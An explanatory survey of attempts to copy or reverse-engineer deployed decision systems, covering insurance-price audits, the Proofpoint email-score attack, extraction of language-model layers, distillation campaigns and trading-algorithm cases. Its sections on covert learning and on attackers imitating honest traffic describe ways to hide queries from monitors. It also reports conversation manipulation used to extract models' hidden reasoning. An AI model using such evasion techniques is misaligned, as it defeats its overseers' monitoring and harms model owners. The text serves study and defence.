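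Suppose the lender uses a secret key to reverse 10% of its decisions, and an application always gets the same answer. A copy that has learned the true rule then agrees with the lender on only 90% of applications, so the defence would count as a success if the test were whether it kept copies below 95% fidelity. But an attacker can still submit pairs of applications that differ in only one feature. Both decisions in a pair are usually genuine, so they differ in 82% of pairs where the change in debt crosses the true boundary, but in only 18% of pairs where age changes. A few dozen pairs are enough to tell these rates apart.

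Age is now relevant by the strict definition, because it helps determine which decisions the lender reverses. But the attacker can still see that debt has a much larger effect, and the lender has given one applicant in ten the wrong decision.

### The limits of monitoring

Vorobeychik and Li prove that an attacker can efficiently copy any classifier from an efficiently learnable class. The attacker runs the same kind of learning algorithm as the owner, but trains on the classifier's answers. This is easier than the owner's task because a perfect fit is guaranteed to exist. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the class of model and can get answers for inputs from the relevant distribution. The copy is guaranteed to match the original closely only on that distribution.

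A monitor could still try to refuse such an attacker, but Khilar gives a limit on how often it can succeed when honest users sometimes behave exactly as the attacker does. If a group of such users appears in a fraction π of weeks and the monitor may raise false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks, it can catch the attack at most α/π of the time. For example, loan advisers might submit several versions of a client's application to see what would get it approved. If they did this in one week out of ten and the lender tolerated false alarms in 1% of weeks, its chance of catching an attacker who behaved the same way would be at most 10%. The limit holds however much computing power the monitor has.

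Khilar also estimates how much an attacker can learn by imitating honest traffic imperfectly. If 1.48% of honest queries would be useful to an attacker, sending the usual mix at 1,640 queries a week for 12 weeks gives 291 useful queries. The attacker can add only about 51 more before a monitor that knew which accounts to watch could be expected to notice. The number of extra useful queries grows with the square root of the traffic, so sending four times as many queries only doubles it. The total of 342 useful queries is far too few to recover a neural network's weights, but Tramèr and colleagues needed only 41 queries on average to recover a logistic regression model that returned scores.

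In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) ask whether an attacker can learn a rule while a monitor that sees every query and answer learns nothing useful from them. Their method assumes that there is no fast way to solve a problem called learning parity with noise, and none is known. The problem is to find a secret set of bit positions from random examples. Each example comes with an answer saying whether an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1, but a few of the answers are wrong.

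The attacker first queries random inputs, then creates a mask by adding together a secret selection of them and flipping a few bits. A monitor that doesn't know the selection can't feasibly distinguish the mask from random bits. The attacker adds the mask to the query they want answered and sends the sum. For a parity rule, the answer to a sum of inputs is the sum of their answers, counting only whether the total is odd or even. The attacker can therefore subtract the mask's contribution, although the flipped bits cause some errors. A more elaborate version finds a rule that predicts almost as well as the best decision tree of moderate size.

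For rules with few relevant features, Canetti and Karchmer also have a method that doesn't depend on the parity problem. The attacker starts with labelled examples that the monitor hasn't seen, changes one feature in each, and queries the changed versions to see whether the label changes. Since the monitor sees only the changed versions, the queries look random to it. Against the lender, an attacker might get the original examples from applicants who already know their results.

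A 2023 proof uses covert learning to establish a limit on every efficient defence that only analyses the distribution of queries. If such a defence lets honest users query freely, it can't reliably stop attackers from extracting models that a moderately sized decision tree could represent, unless the parity problem is easier than cryptographers believe.

These results don't refute Miller and colleagues' objection. The basic covert-learning methods produce queries that look like uniformly random bit strings, so the queries are hidden only where honest ones look like that too. They would stand out among photographs or loan applications. The 2023 work extends the method to features that take some values more often than others, but only if the rule has very few relevant features and the features are independent. Real applicants' incomes and ages are correlated, so neither result settles whether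 a monitor could protect the lender.

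## Observations of systems in use

Researchers have also probed other people's systems that were serving real customers. Unlike Tramèr and colleagues, who attacked their own models on Amazon and BigML, these researchers could seldom check their findings against the model itself.

### An audit of car insurance prices in Italy

European Union law bars insurers from using gender to set premiums, and in 2014 Italy's insurance regulator asked insurers to stop using country of birth. Insurance websites still ask for both. In *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021) tested whether the answers affect the price.

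The researchers filled in the form on a popular price-comparison website, which returned between 5 and 12 quotes per query. They varied seven features: gender, birthplace, age, city of residence, car, yearly mileage and claims history. The permitted combinations made 2,160 driver profiles, for which nine insurers returned 19,608 quotes over 17 days in July 2020. By the researchers' standard, two drivers who differ only in birthplace, for example, should get the same quotes. This matches the strict definition of an irrelevant feature, which is one that never changes the output when it alone is changed.

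Prices on a live website can change for reasons unrelated to the customer's profile, such as an insurer updating its formula or the website testing different versions on different visitors. Fabris and colleagues therefore grouped the profiles into blocks of 12, with one profile for each combination of gender and birthplace and all other details the same. They queried each block in random order, usually in a single session. They planned to repeat each block's first query to measure the noise, but because of a design flaw they ran only 71 of the 180 repeats.

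The table shows how the yearly premium changed. A positive figure means that the driver described in the first column paid more.

| Change to the profile | Median change in the cheapest quote | Median change in the average of the five cheapest | Pairs whose five-quote averages were within €5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome instead of Milan | €10 | €7 | 5% |
| Born in Naples instead of Milan | €27 | €53 | 6% |
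| Born in Romania instead of Milan | €17 | €39 | 9% |
| Born in Ghana instead of Milan | €57 | €84 | 5% |
| Born in Laos instead of Milan | €56 | €78 | 6% |
| Female instead of male | €0 | €0 | 39% |
| No change (repeated query) | €0 | €0 | 89% |

Birthplace clearly had an effect, on average smaller than that of age, city, car or claims history but larger than that of gender. Mileage had little effect, although trade publications call it important. Fabris and colleagues suspect that insurers give it little weight because they can't check the mileage drivers report.

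The median price difference between otherwise identical men and women was zero, but 61% of the pairs differed by more than €5, compared with 11% of the repeated queries. Leaving out the most extreme 5% of pairs at each end, women paid between €173 less and €187 more than men. So gender appears to affect the price even though neither sex pays more overall, and an auditor who compared only the averages for men and women would have missed this.

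The website combines many pricing models, which makes it harder to tell who is using gender. If one insurer is missing from a driver's results, the cheapest price can rise without any insurer changing its quote. Fabris and colleagues looked at the 5% of pairs in which the woman's cheapest quote compared worst with the man's. In 84% of them, the insurer that gave the man his cheapest quote was missing from the woman's results. Some of these insurers may be missing for reasons unrelated to gender, because 17% of repeated queries returned one quote more or fewer than the original.

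Other missing quotes were too regular to be noise. One insurer never quoted for 18-year-olds, and another never quoted for drivers with the worst claims history, though both always quoted for everyone else. A missing quote can therefore reveal part of an insurer's decision rule.

To check that the comparison website wasn't causing the differences, the researchers collected 288 quotes directly from one insurer's website in December 2020. Drivers born in Naples paid a median of €144 more than those born in Milan, almost the same as the €143 this insurer charged through the comparison website. For drivers born in Ghana or Laos, the median surcharge was €213, and in the worst 5% of pairs the surcharge was more than €1,100. Of the 24 repeated queries, 23 matched to within €5.

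This is strong evidence that the insurer's prices depend on birthplace, but it doesn't show why. Only 69 citizens of Laos lived in Italy, so the insurer can't have had much data on how they drive. The medians and the highest surcharges on its website were identical for Ghana and Laos, which suggests that it groups the two countries together. One insurer had previously defended using birthplace as an indication of where a driver got their licence. That can hardly explain these prices, because the insurer's form asked when the driver had arrived in Italy, and the invented drivers had arrived two years before getting their licences.

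In AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace*, a driver named Enwerenezor explains that insurers' systems already hold customers' details under their tax codes, so customers can't see what someone born elsewhere would pay. The auditors could see those prices by inventing drivers.

### Later audits in Italy and Ireland

Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, repeated the Italian audit in January 2024 with 7,680 queries and added education, profession and marital status. The comparison website blocked their automated queries even though they kept switching IP addresses. They collected some quotes by hand and dropped several values from the experiment, including Rome as a place of residence.

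| Change to the profile | Median change in the cheapest quote | Median change in the average of the five cheapest | Pairs whose five-quote averages were within €5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome instead of Milan | €8 | €2 | 71% |
| Born in Naples instead of Milan | €29 | €113 | 4% |
| Born in Morocco instead of Milan | €125 | €252 | 0% |
| Born in China instead of Milan | €103 | €128 | 4% |
| Living in Naples instead of Milan | €147 | €278 | 23% |
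| Aged 25 instead of 32 | €64 | €211 | 1% |
| No qualifications instead of a master's degree | €0 | €99 | 29% |
| Looking for work instead of employed | €0 | €22 | 24% |
| Widowed instead of married | €0 | €35 | 25% |
| Female instead of male | €0 | €0 | 78% |
| No change (repeated query) | €0 | €0 | 98% |

Birthplace still affected quotes three and a half years after the first audit. The surcharge for being born in Naples, measured by the five-quote average, was higher than before, but this doesn't prove that insurers had become stricter, because the two audits used different mixes of drivers.

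Education had no effect on the typical driver's cheapest quote but a large effect on the five-quote average. This would happen if the cheapest insurer ignored education and some of the others didn't. Rondina and colleagues suggest that education, profession and marital status may stand in for age. That seems unlikely to fully explain the effect, since the insurers already knew each driver's age and both profiles had the same age.

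Rondina and colleagues published their data and code. The data from the first audit have no public link, according to the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), so other researchers can't easily recheck that audit.

An Irish audit shows how hard it is to separate the effects of features that change together. In *Pricing risk* (2024), Byrne used automated scripts to collect nearly 40,000 quotes from ten insurers' websites. Claims history and age had the most influence on the price, followed by location, and occupation also mattered. But each invented driver's years of experience were their age minus 18, so no analysis of the quotes could separate the effect of age from that of experience. Prices were also higher in places with more crime, more deprivation and more ethnic diversity. These tend to occur together, and an auditor can't change a town's crime rate while keeping everything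 else the same. Byrne acknowledges that the study can't explain why the prices differ.

Byrne found no gap between men's and women's quotes and concluded that the EU ban on gender pricing is working well in Ireland. The Italian results suggest this conclusion is premature, because large differences in opposite directions can average to zero. Byrne also ranked the features by applying SHAP to a random forest trained on the quotes. This ranking applies to the random forest and may not hold for the insurers' own models.

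Audits that analyse existing market data instead of sending matched queries depend even more on the statistics. UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* describes a test of 34 insurers in Illinois for proxy discrimination (disadvantaging a group through some other feature, such as postcode). The test found no evidence against any of them with a commonly used formula for the margin of error, but found a statistically significant effect at all 34 with a corrected formula. The researcher, Huang, presented this as an illustration of the method because the data contained only neighbourhood averages and inferred demographics.

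### Proofpoint's email scores

Proofpoint's Email Protection, a product that filters companies' email, wrote its scores into message headers, which email programs normally hide. Two security researchers noticed this and presented an attack at DerbyCon in 2019. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes their code as a tool for collecting scored emails and building a "copy-cat" model.

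MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an attack on a system that scores emails. The attackers sent "many emails" through the system (the entry gives no number) and collected the scores from the headers. Each header contained several scores, and they chose one that was correlated with the others and generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. They then trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in an email, ignoring their order. They used this copy to identify which words raised the score and which, such as "software", lowered it.

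The researchers then tested what they had learned on the real system, where the emails they wrote received better scores. This is more convincing than the copy's word list alone because it shows that at least some of the words affected Proofpoint's score, or were closely tied to something that did. The word list may still have been incomplete, and the copy may have scored ordinary mail differently.

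NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes the risk as attackers writing emails that get favorable scores. MITRE ATLAS goes further, stating that the researchers bypassed the protection system. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how useful the scores were, saying that the copied score was an interim result that the product did not use directly to block spam. The company also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers had a second filter that adjusted scores for each recipient. Proofpoint rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10.

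Both accounts could be true, since an email can get a better interim score and still not be delivered. Proofpoint had an interest in playing the problem down, but it admitted that the flaw affected every version of Email Protection. Frequent updates would gradually make a copy out of date, but how quickly depends on how much the updates change, which Proofpoint didn't say. The scores had helped outsiders, and the company told customers that they could remove them from the headers without making the filter less effective.

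Outsiders sometimes learn the features without any queries. In another case in the MITRE ATLAS catalogue, Kaspersky's antivirus software calculated a file's features on the user's computer and sent them to a model in the cloud. Researchers learned the features by reverse-engineering the local software, but they still needed the model's answers to train a copy of it. They used the copy to disguise malicious files, most of which evaded the real detector.

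### Copying commercial language models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the parameters of the last layer of two OpenAI language models in commercial use, ada and babbage, for under $20.

A language model gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its last layer calculates these scores by multiplying a much shorter list of internal numbers by a table of weights. Suppose a model has 100,000 tokens and 2,048 internal numbers. Each response contains 100,000 scores, but after 2,048 sufficiently different responses, every new one is a weighted sum of those the attackers already have. They can find the length of the internal list by counting the responses needed to reach this point. From the same responses, they can also recover the layer's weights, though mixed together by an unknown transformation.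 The services didn't return all the scores, so the attackers first had to reconstruct them by adjusting individual tokens' scores and observing the results.

In one of the few field cases where the owner checked the result, OpenAI worked with the researchers to confirm that their method worked. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. The attack recovered only a small part of each model and didn't show which parts of a prompt influence the response. Carlini and colleagues explain that attacks on ReLU networks don't extend to the rest of a language model because an attacker can't change input tokens by tiny amounts, the outputs have limited precision, and the model is far larger and contains other kinds of components.

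The attacks that AI companies reported in 2026 are closer to training a substitute. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it to Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of roughly 670 per account, so a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account would hardly have slowed the companies down.

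In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies, including those three, in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They date the activity to at least late 2024 and describe companies spreading their requests over many providers to avoid detection. The accusers include commercial competitors and a rival government. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

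Some campaigns seek a model's hidden reasoning as well as its final answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) describes an operation, first seen in early July, to extract the reasoning that its models produce while working through a task. The operators manipulated their conversations with the models rather than breaking into a database. In OpenAI's internal tests, such attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

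These campaigns seek accuracy rather than the fidelity needed to predict the lender's decisions. A company distilling a language model wants its own model to get better at programming or mathematics, preferably without copying the original's mistakes. Its model can already write and reason to some extent, and the original's answers serve as worked examples. The company can succeed without learning any of the original's parameters or why it answers as it does. There is also no short list of features to discover, because the input can be any text.

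The difference affects which defences are useful. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. That could seriously hamper a campaign that needs millions of answers, but even a 99% cut would leave 160,000 of 16 million exchanges, far more than anyone would need to recover a simple rule like the lender's.

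### Why the published cases are a biased sample

Nobody knows how often outsiders try to reverse-engineer live models, so the published cases can't give a success rate. MITRE ATLAS accepted only 31 case studies between 2020 and 2025, according to Trend Micro, a security company, and many concern other kinds of attack. Pearce and Landers were security researchers with a conference talk to give, whereas a spammer would have had good reason to keep a success secret and no reason to report a failure.

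AI companies can report only the campaigns they detect, which are likely to be the larger and clumsier ones. Khilar's simulated attackers nearly always escaped detection when they sent real users' prompts. Martindale points out that a developer can also buy conversations other people have had with a model, which is hard for the model's owner to spot. If distillers switched to methods Anthropic couldn't detect, Anthropic would measure less copying even if the true amount hadn't fallen.

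Audits probably have a similar bias, because a finding of discrimination attracts more attention than a finding that prices are the same. Secret trading rules are harder still to study, since a trader who has worked one out makes money only while others don't know it. Such a case may become public only if it goes to court, as when Norway prosecuted two day traders who had learned to predict the automated trading system of the firm Timber Hill.

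## Trading rules: a court case and evidence from markets

Timber Hill was a market maker, a firm that offers all day to buy a share at one price, the bid, and sell it at a higher price, the ask, and earns the difference. On the Oslo stock exchange, a program set both of its prices. In 2007 and 2008, two Norwegians who didn't know each other worked out how the program reacted to trades, and each made money from it. TradeWinds names them as Peder Veiby, who traded shares to pay for business school, and Svend Egil Larsen, a professional day trader.

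Norway's Supreme Court acquitted both men on 2 May 2012. Its judgment, *HR-2012-00919-A*, describes what they noticed, did and earned.

### How the two traders moved Timber Hill's prices

Veiby and Larsen watched the orders and trades in a few shares that seldom changed hands. They saw that the bid and the ask both moved automatically after a trade, whatever the number of shares. It didn't even matter whether the buyer had taken all the shares on offer. They guessed that a computer was setting the prices, and then traded against it in three phases:

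1. They bought a fairly large block of shares at the program's ordinary ask. The program raised both its prices, and the trade confirmation told them that the seller was Timber Hill.
2. They bought a few more shares at the higher ask, fewer than the program was offering. The program withdrew the rest and raised both prices again. They repeated this until the bid was high enough for them to sell the large block at a profit.
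3. They sold everything back to Timber Hill at the raised bid. The program lowered its prices as they sold, so the last shares fetched less than the first.

They also did the reverse, selling first, pushing the price down with small sales and buying back more cheaply.

To see where the profit came from, suppose the program starts with a bid of 99 kroner and an ask of 101. It raises both prices by 1 krone whenever someone buys from it and lowers both by 1 krone whenever someone sells to it.

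| Trade | Price per share | Bid and ask afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,000 shares | 101 | 100 and 102 |
| Buy 10 shares, five times | 102, 103, 104, 105, 106 | 105 and 107 |
| Sell 500 shares | 105 | 104 and 106 |
| Sell 500 shares | 104 | 103 and 105 |
| Sell 50 shares | 103 | 102 and 104 |

The trader pays 106,200 kroner and receives 109,650, a gain of 3,450 before brokerage fees. The 50 extra shares cost 5,200 kroner and bring in 5,150. The trader has raised the bid on the other 1,000 shares by 5 kroner for a loss of 50 kroner.

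The trick works only because the program adjusts its prices without regard to the size of each trade. If the program had raised its prices by 1 krone for every 1,000 shares sold, the five small purchases would have raised the bid only from 100 to 100.05, and the trader would have lost at least 1,000 kroner on the round trip.

According to Norges Høyesterett, the method worked mainly because of the programming. It also worked because few other people were trading these shares, so nobody disturbed the price movement. The traders still had to finish quickly, often within a few minutes, before someone else broke the pattern.

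### The record

Prosecutors charged each sequence of trades as a separate count of market manipulation.

| | Veiby | Larsen |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 21 November 2007 to 31 March 2008 | 9 January to 14 March 2008 |
| Counts | 42 | 30 |
| Gross gain | NOK 243,000 | NOK 156,442 |
| Suspended prison sentence, October 2010 | 120 days | 90 days |
| Confiscation ordered, October 2010 | NOK 165,000 | NOK 105,000 |

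The gains averaged about 5,800 kroner per count for Veiby and 5,200 for Larsen, before brokerage. Some sequences lost money. An appeal court acquitted both men in October 2011, and the prosecution took the case to the Supreme Court.

The exchange's surveillance system raised automatic alarms about the trading several times from December 2007. On 14 March 2008, the exchange halted trading in Odfjell, one of the three shares involved, because its price was swinging so much. According to AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, which reprints a Financial Times report, Larsen said he was bored in Florida, waiting for his family to wake up, and placed some larger trades that attracted attention. An attacker who needs only small probes can keep them inconspicuous, but may need larger trades to profit from what the probes reveal.

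### How much of the rule they had recovered

Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* overstates what the pair needed to know when it says they cracked Timber Hill's algorithms. They had found that the direction of a trade affected the program's next prices and that its size apparently didn't. They didn't need to know how the program chose its first prices in the morning, or whether its prices also depended on other shares, the time of day or the number of shares Timber Hill already held. Nothing in the judgment suggests that they could have built a copy of the program or listed its parameters.

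Their discovery was nonetheless the valuable part. A substitute model could have predicted Timber Hill's prices accurately on ordinary days and still missed the weakness, because a long run of tiny purchases at rising prices would be unusual in the data. Changing the size of a trade but not its direction shows the weakness directly, much like the earlier tests that change one input.

The judgment describes a programmed pricing rule and attributes the flaw to how it was programmed. It doesn't show that Timber Hill had trained a model on data. The case is therefore evidence of what outsiders can learn from an automated trader's behaviour, and applies to trained models only by analogy. A trained model could have the same flaw if, for example, its developers had left trade size out of its inputs. It could also respond to many features at once, a pattern that two people watching a screen would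 find much harder to spot.

### Why the court acquitted them

The Norwegian statute defined manipulation to include trades that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and trades that secure an abnormal or artificial price. All five judges agreed that the conduct fitted both descriptions.

Judge Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, accepted that the purchases were real and that the traders could lose money on them. But she found that they made the small purchases to move the price, whereas an ordinary speculator tries to profit from movements that happen anyway. The resulting prices were artificial because they came from the program's automatic response rather than ordinary supply and demand. It didn't matter that they lasted only minutes. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled that an artificial price needn't last for any minimum time, in an earlier case where a trader held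 a share's price at €73 for one second, bought 4,350 shares and saw the price settle at €80.15.

Webster nevertheless voted to acquit. Norwegian criminal law has an unwritten exception for conduct that a statute's words cover but that the legislature didn't mean to punish. She gave several reasons for applying it:

- Expert witnesses and other market participants regarded the method as generally accepted.
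- The traders had acted openly and given no false information.
- They were small, and they usually bought less than the program offered, so other investors had little reason to conclude that the share was too cheap.
- Their trading removed an inefficiency, because Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices in this way.

Webster also considered how a ban would affect automated trading. A firm might sensibly choose a cheap, imperfect program and accept losses to clever opponents, since a better program could cost more than it saved. She was reluctant to use criminal penalties to stop other investors from adapting to a pattern that such a firm had programmed. She reached her conclusion with doubt, because the traders had plainly intended to move the price for no worthy purpose.

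Judge Tønder dissented. He thought the traders had created artificial prices only to profit from them, which could not be a legitimate reason. If they wanted credit for exposing a flaw, they should have told the financial regulator. He also rejected the comparison with beating a bad human trader, because a person who priced shares this way would soon notice the losses and stop. The program could not correct itself, so the mispricing went on for months. Tønder gave little weight to the small sums or to the lack of proven losses for anyone but Timber Hill. The head of the derivatives department at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times, and price swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's products.

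Judge Tjomsland sided with Tønder, while Endresen and Falkanger sided with Webster, so the traders won by three votes to two.

The dissent seems right to question how open the trading was. Webster herself wrote that only a trained observer could see that the price changes didn't reflect real interest in the shares, and that other investors could see which broker handled the trades but not that one person was behind them. The traders didn't lie, but that doesn't make their trading fully open. The narrow vote, the doubt and the reliance on small trades in rarely traded shares make the judgment a poor guide for someone planning the same thing on a larger scale. It also interprets rules based on a 2003 EU directive that has since been replaced.

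### Why a market is a worse source of answers than a prediction service

Querying a prediction service costs a small fixed fee. In a market, the attacker has to trade, and the cost depends on the prices. In the invented example, buying 10 shares at 101 raises the bid to 100, so selling them again loses 10 kroner. Doing the same with 1,000 shares loses 1,000 kroner. Comparing a small trade with a large one therefore costs 1,010 kroner before brokerage. That is worth paying if it reveals a flaw that earns 3,450 kroner each time, though it is far more than Amazon's $0.0001 per prediction.

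Attacks that need many queries soon become prohibitively expensive. Adaptive retraining, the label-only attack that Tramèr and colleagues ran on two-class logistic models, took 827 queries on average. If each query were a round trip of 10 shares, with 50 kroner in brokerage on each of the two trades, the attack would cost about 91,000 kroner, more than half of Larsen's total earnings.

A probe also changes the market the attacker is studying. A lender's classifier gives the same answer every time someone sends the same application, but Timber Hill's program changed its prices after one purchase, so a second purchase started from the new prices. The attacker therefore can't repeat a query to check the result without either waiting for the market to settle or modeling the effect of the earlier trades.

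Other people's trades make a program's response harder to measure. Suppose a program raises its ask by 1 krone after a purchase, but news and other orders also move the ask in the same minute, by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.50 kroner. Measuring the program's response with a standard error of 0.05 kroner would take (0.50/0.05)² = 100 probes. If the other movements had a standard deviation of only 0.05 kroner, one probe would give the same precision. This is one reason a rule that is easy to infer in a thinly traded share could be very hard to infer in a popular one.

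The attacker usually can't choose the inputs either, because a trading rule may depend on interest rates, the prices of other shares, news or the owner's existing holdings. The attacker may not even know which inputs the rule uses, whereas most laboratory attacks start with a complete list. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that general research on machine-learning attacks leaves out features of finance such as inputs that reach a model only through the market, limits on what an attacker can afford, and continual retraining.

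An owner who notices the losses can also change the rule. Timber Hill's program behaved the same way for months, but the traders' discovery became worthless once the company changed the program.

Timber Hill's rule was easier to recover than most in one respect, because a market maker has to publish its prices. Every trade gave the attackers two new prices, and they could also watch the prices change at no cost when other people traded. A fund that trades only occasionally reveals far less. Outsiders see its orders, but on days when it doesn't trade, they can't tell whether it came close.

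### What watching orders can and cannot identify

Passive observation costs little and doesn't disturb the market. It can show how a program responds to a factor that varies independently of others in the record. If other investors make both large and small purchases, and a program's prices rise equally after both, an observer has good evidence that purchase size doesn't affect the program's response within that range.

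Inferring a trading rule from observed trades works poorly when two possible causes move together. Suppose a fund buys a shipping company's shares on 40 days, each time after the share price has fallen by at least 2%. Oil prices had also fallen on 38 of those days. The fund could be reacting to the share price, to oil, or to something else that moves both. Only two of the purchases help distinguish the first two explanations, and the fund might have made those for an unrelated reason. The observer can also look for days when only one of the two prices fell and the fund did nothing. If such days are rare, a longer record of the same kind will add useful evidence only slowly.

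An attacker who could push down the share price without moving the price of oil would soon learn the answer. But this would cost money, and trading to create a price is what the prosecutors in Norway called manipulation.

Analyzing the fund's past orders cannot reveal an instruction that has never been triggered, such as one to sell everything if prices fall by 20% in a day. Observers also have to work out which orders belong to the fund, because exchanges often conceal who is trading and a fund can use several brokers.

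An observer may still predict the fund's next purchase well enough to profit from it. Someone who buys whenever oil and the share price both fall will usually be right that the fund is about to buy, without knowing which of the two it follows. This is a form of fidelity, and like that of the substitute models described earlier, it fails when the two features stop moving together.

Many cryptocurrency markets record every transaction publicly, and pending transactions are often visible before they take effect. Brachmann (2024), in *Towards understanding Multi-block Maximal*, a thesis on how traders profit from the order of transactions, notes that traders hide their strategies because rivals would replicate them. In an extreme form of copying without understanding, some bots still copy other traders' profitable transactions without recovering the rule that produced them.

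### Hiding information by trading at random

Economists have studied how a trader should behave when others learn from their orders. Huddart, Hughes and Levine's *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (2001) considers an insider who knows a share's true value but must publish each trade after making it.

Suppose there are two rounds of trading. In each, other people buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price seeing only the total of all orders. After the first round, the insider publishes how many shares they traded.

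If the insider always bought in proportion to how underpriced the share was, the published number would reveal the share's true value. The market maker would correct the price, and the insider would earn nothing in the second round. But if the market maker trusted the number completely, the insider could buy the wrong amount in the first round, push the price to the wrong level and make a large profit in the second, so a fixed rule can't last.

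The solution is to add a random amount to the first trade:

x = β(v − p) + z,

where v is the true value, p is the starting price, β is how strongly the insider trades on the difference, and z is random. In the two-round model with normally distributed values and orders, the insider does best when z accounts for exactly half of the variance of x. If the other traders' total order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares, the informative part and the random part of the insider's trade each have a standard deviation of about 707. Publishing the trade then removes only half of the market's uncertainty about the share, measured as variance. In the second round the insider adds no noise, because there is no later profit to protect.

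The trade is like a noisy answer to a query, but randomness hurts the insider less than it hurts the owner of a randomised classifier, because the insider's losses in the first round lead to a better price in the second.

In Yang and Zhu's *Back-Running* (2020), trades are not published, but a second trader gets an imperfect view of the informed investor's past orders. This trader knows nothing else about the share, infers from the orders what the investor knew, and trades in the same direction. Yang and Zhu find that the informed investor should randomise their orders only if the second trader's view is precise enough. When the view is poor, its errors already hide the investor's information, and adding noise would waste money.

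In both models, everyone knows how the informed trader turns information into orders, and the secret is the information itself, v. An attacker on a prediction service knows the input and wants to recover the rule. An outsider watching a real fund may know neither the information nor the rule, so a single purchase could reflect good news about the company or a rule to buy every Tuesday.

Some evidence suggests that fast traders learn from large orders. A pension fund that wants a million shares usually buys them in many small pieces over hours or days. Van Kervel and Menkveld's *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (2019) compared such orders in Swedish shares with the trades of high-frequency firms. At first the firms tended to take the other side, selling while the institution bought. For the institutions' best-informed orders, they eventually switched to trading in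 the same direction. This fits the theory that the firms gradually detect the order, but they may also have reacted to the same news as the institution. Even if they did detect the order, they learned that someone was still buying but little about why.

Norges Høyesterett observed that an investor who hides the size of a purchase by placing only small orders, to keep the price from rising, could fall within the statute's words about misleading signals. Webster gave this as an example of conduct that lawmakers clearly hadn't meant to punish.

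### Tricking an algorithm with a guess about one feature

An attacker may be able to exploit a trading program after guessing one feature it probably uses. Many high-frequency programs react to an imbalance between the buy and sell orders waiting on an exchange. In a tactic called spoofing, a trader can place large buy orders, wait for the programs to push the price up, sell to them, and cancel the buy orders. Dechert's *Stage set for second ever criminal spoofing trial* reports that US regulators and prosecutors consider algorithmic traders especially susceptible to spoofing.

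The spoofer doesn't have to study any particular program, because so many react to an imbalance between buy and sell orders. A successful spoof is evidence that some program responds to the imbalance, but it doesn't show whose program it is or how strongly it responds.

Spoofing differs from the Norwegian trades because the spoofer never intends to carry out the large orders. It also breaks the written rules of regulated exchanges. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), a group that lobbies for decentralised finance, argued in a proposed court brief that those rules made spoofing fraudulent in some American cases. It said traders had agreed to the rules, so placing an order implied an honest intention to trade. The group wanted to distinguish those cases from the prosecution of two brothers who had tricked cryptocurrency bots.

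### United States v. Peraire-Bueno

The case concerned Ethereum, a network that keeps a public record of cryptocurrency transactions in units called blocks. Some bots look for pending purchases that will push up a price. They buy just before the purchase and sell just after it, which traders call a sandwich. Outsiders can test such a bot's decision rule by submitting transactions and seeing which ones it tries to sandwich.

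Anton and James Peraire-Bueno made about $25 million from such bots in April 2023. The prosecutors' account, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*, is that they planned for months and "learned the trading behaviors" of their victims. The press release doesn't explain how they learned them. The indictment does describe the bait. As the defence summarises it in *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), the alleged scheme ran as follows:

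1. The brothers proposed eight "lure transactions", which they expected the bots to sandwich.
2. The bots spent about $25 million on the cryptocurrencies involved, planning to sell them again straight after the lures.
3. The brothers also ran validators, computers that propose new blocks. They sent a false signature to a piece of software called a relay, which then revealed the contents of the block before it was final.
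4. They let the bots' purchases go ahead but replaced the lures with sales of their own holdings of the same cryptocurrencies.
5. The bots could no longer sell, and what they had bought was, according to the indictment, effectively worthless.

The defence disputed some of this, including the claim that the cryptocurrencies were hard to sell.

The lures worked as queries with a very large payoff. To design them, the brothers had to predict which pending transactions would attract the bots and how much the bots would spend, but not how the bots would behave in any other situation. The case is weaker evidence about reverse-engineering than the Norwegian one, because the profit also required a flaw in the relay and control of a validator. Veiby and Larsen had nothing comparable.

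A jury couldn't agree on a verdict in November 2025. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. She ruled that the prosecution had failed to show any material misrepresentation, which a wire fraud conviction requires, and the other charges failed as a result. Toon's *Code is Law* (2026) reports that she called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". According to DL News, a defence lawyer had argued at a hearing earlier in 2026 that the lures contained no promise about the order in which transactions would appear.

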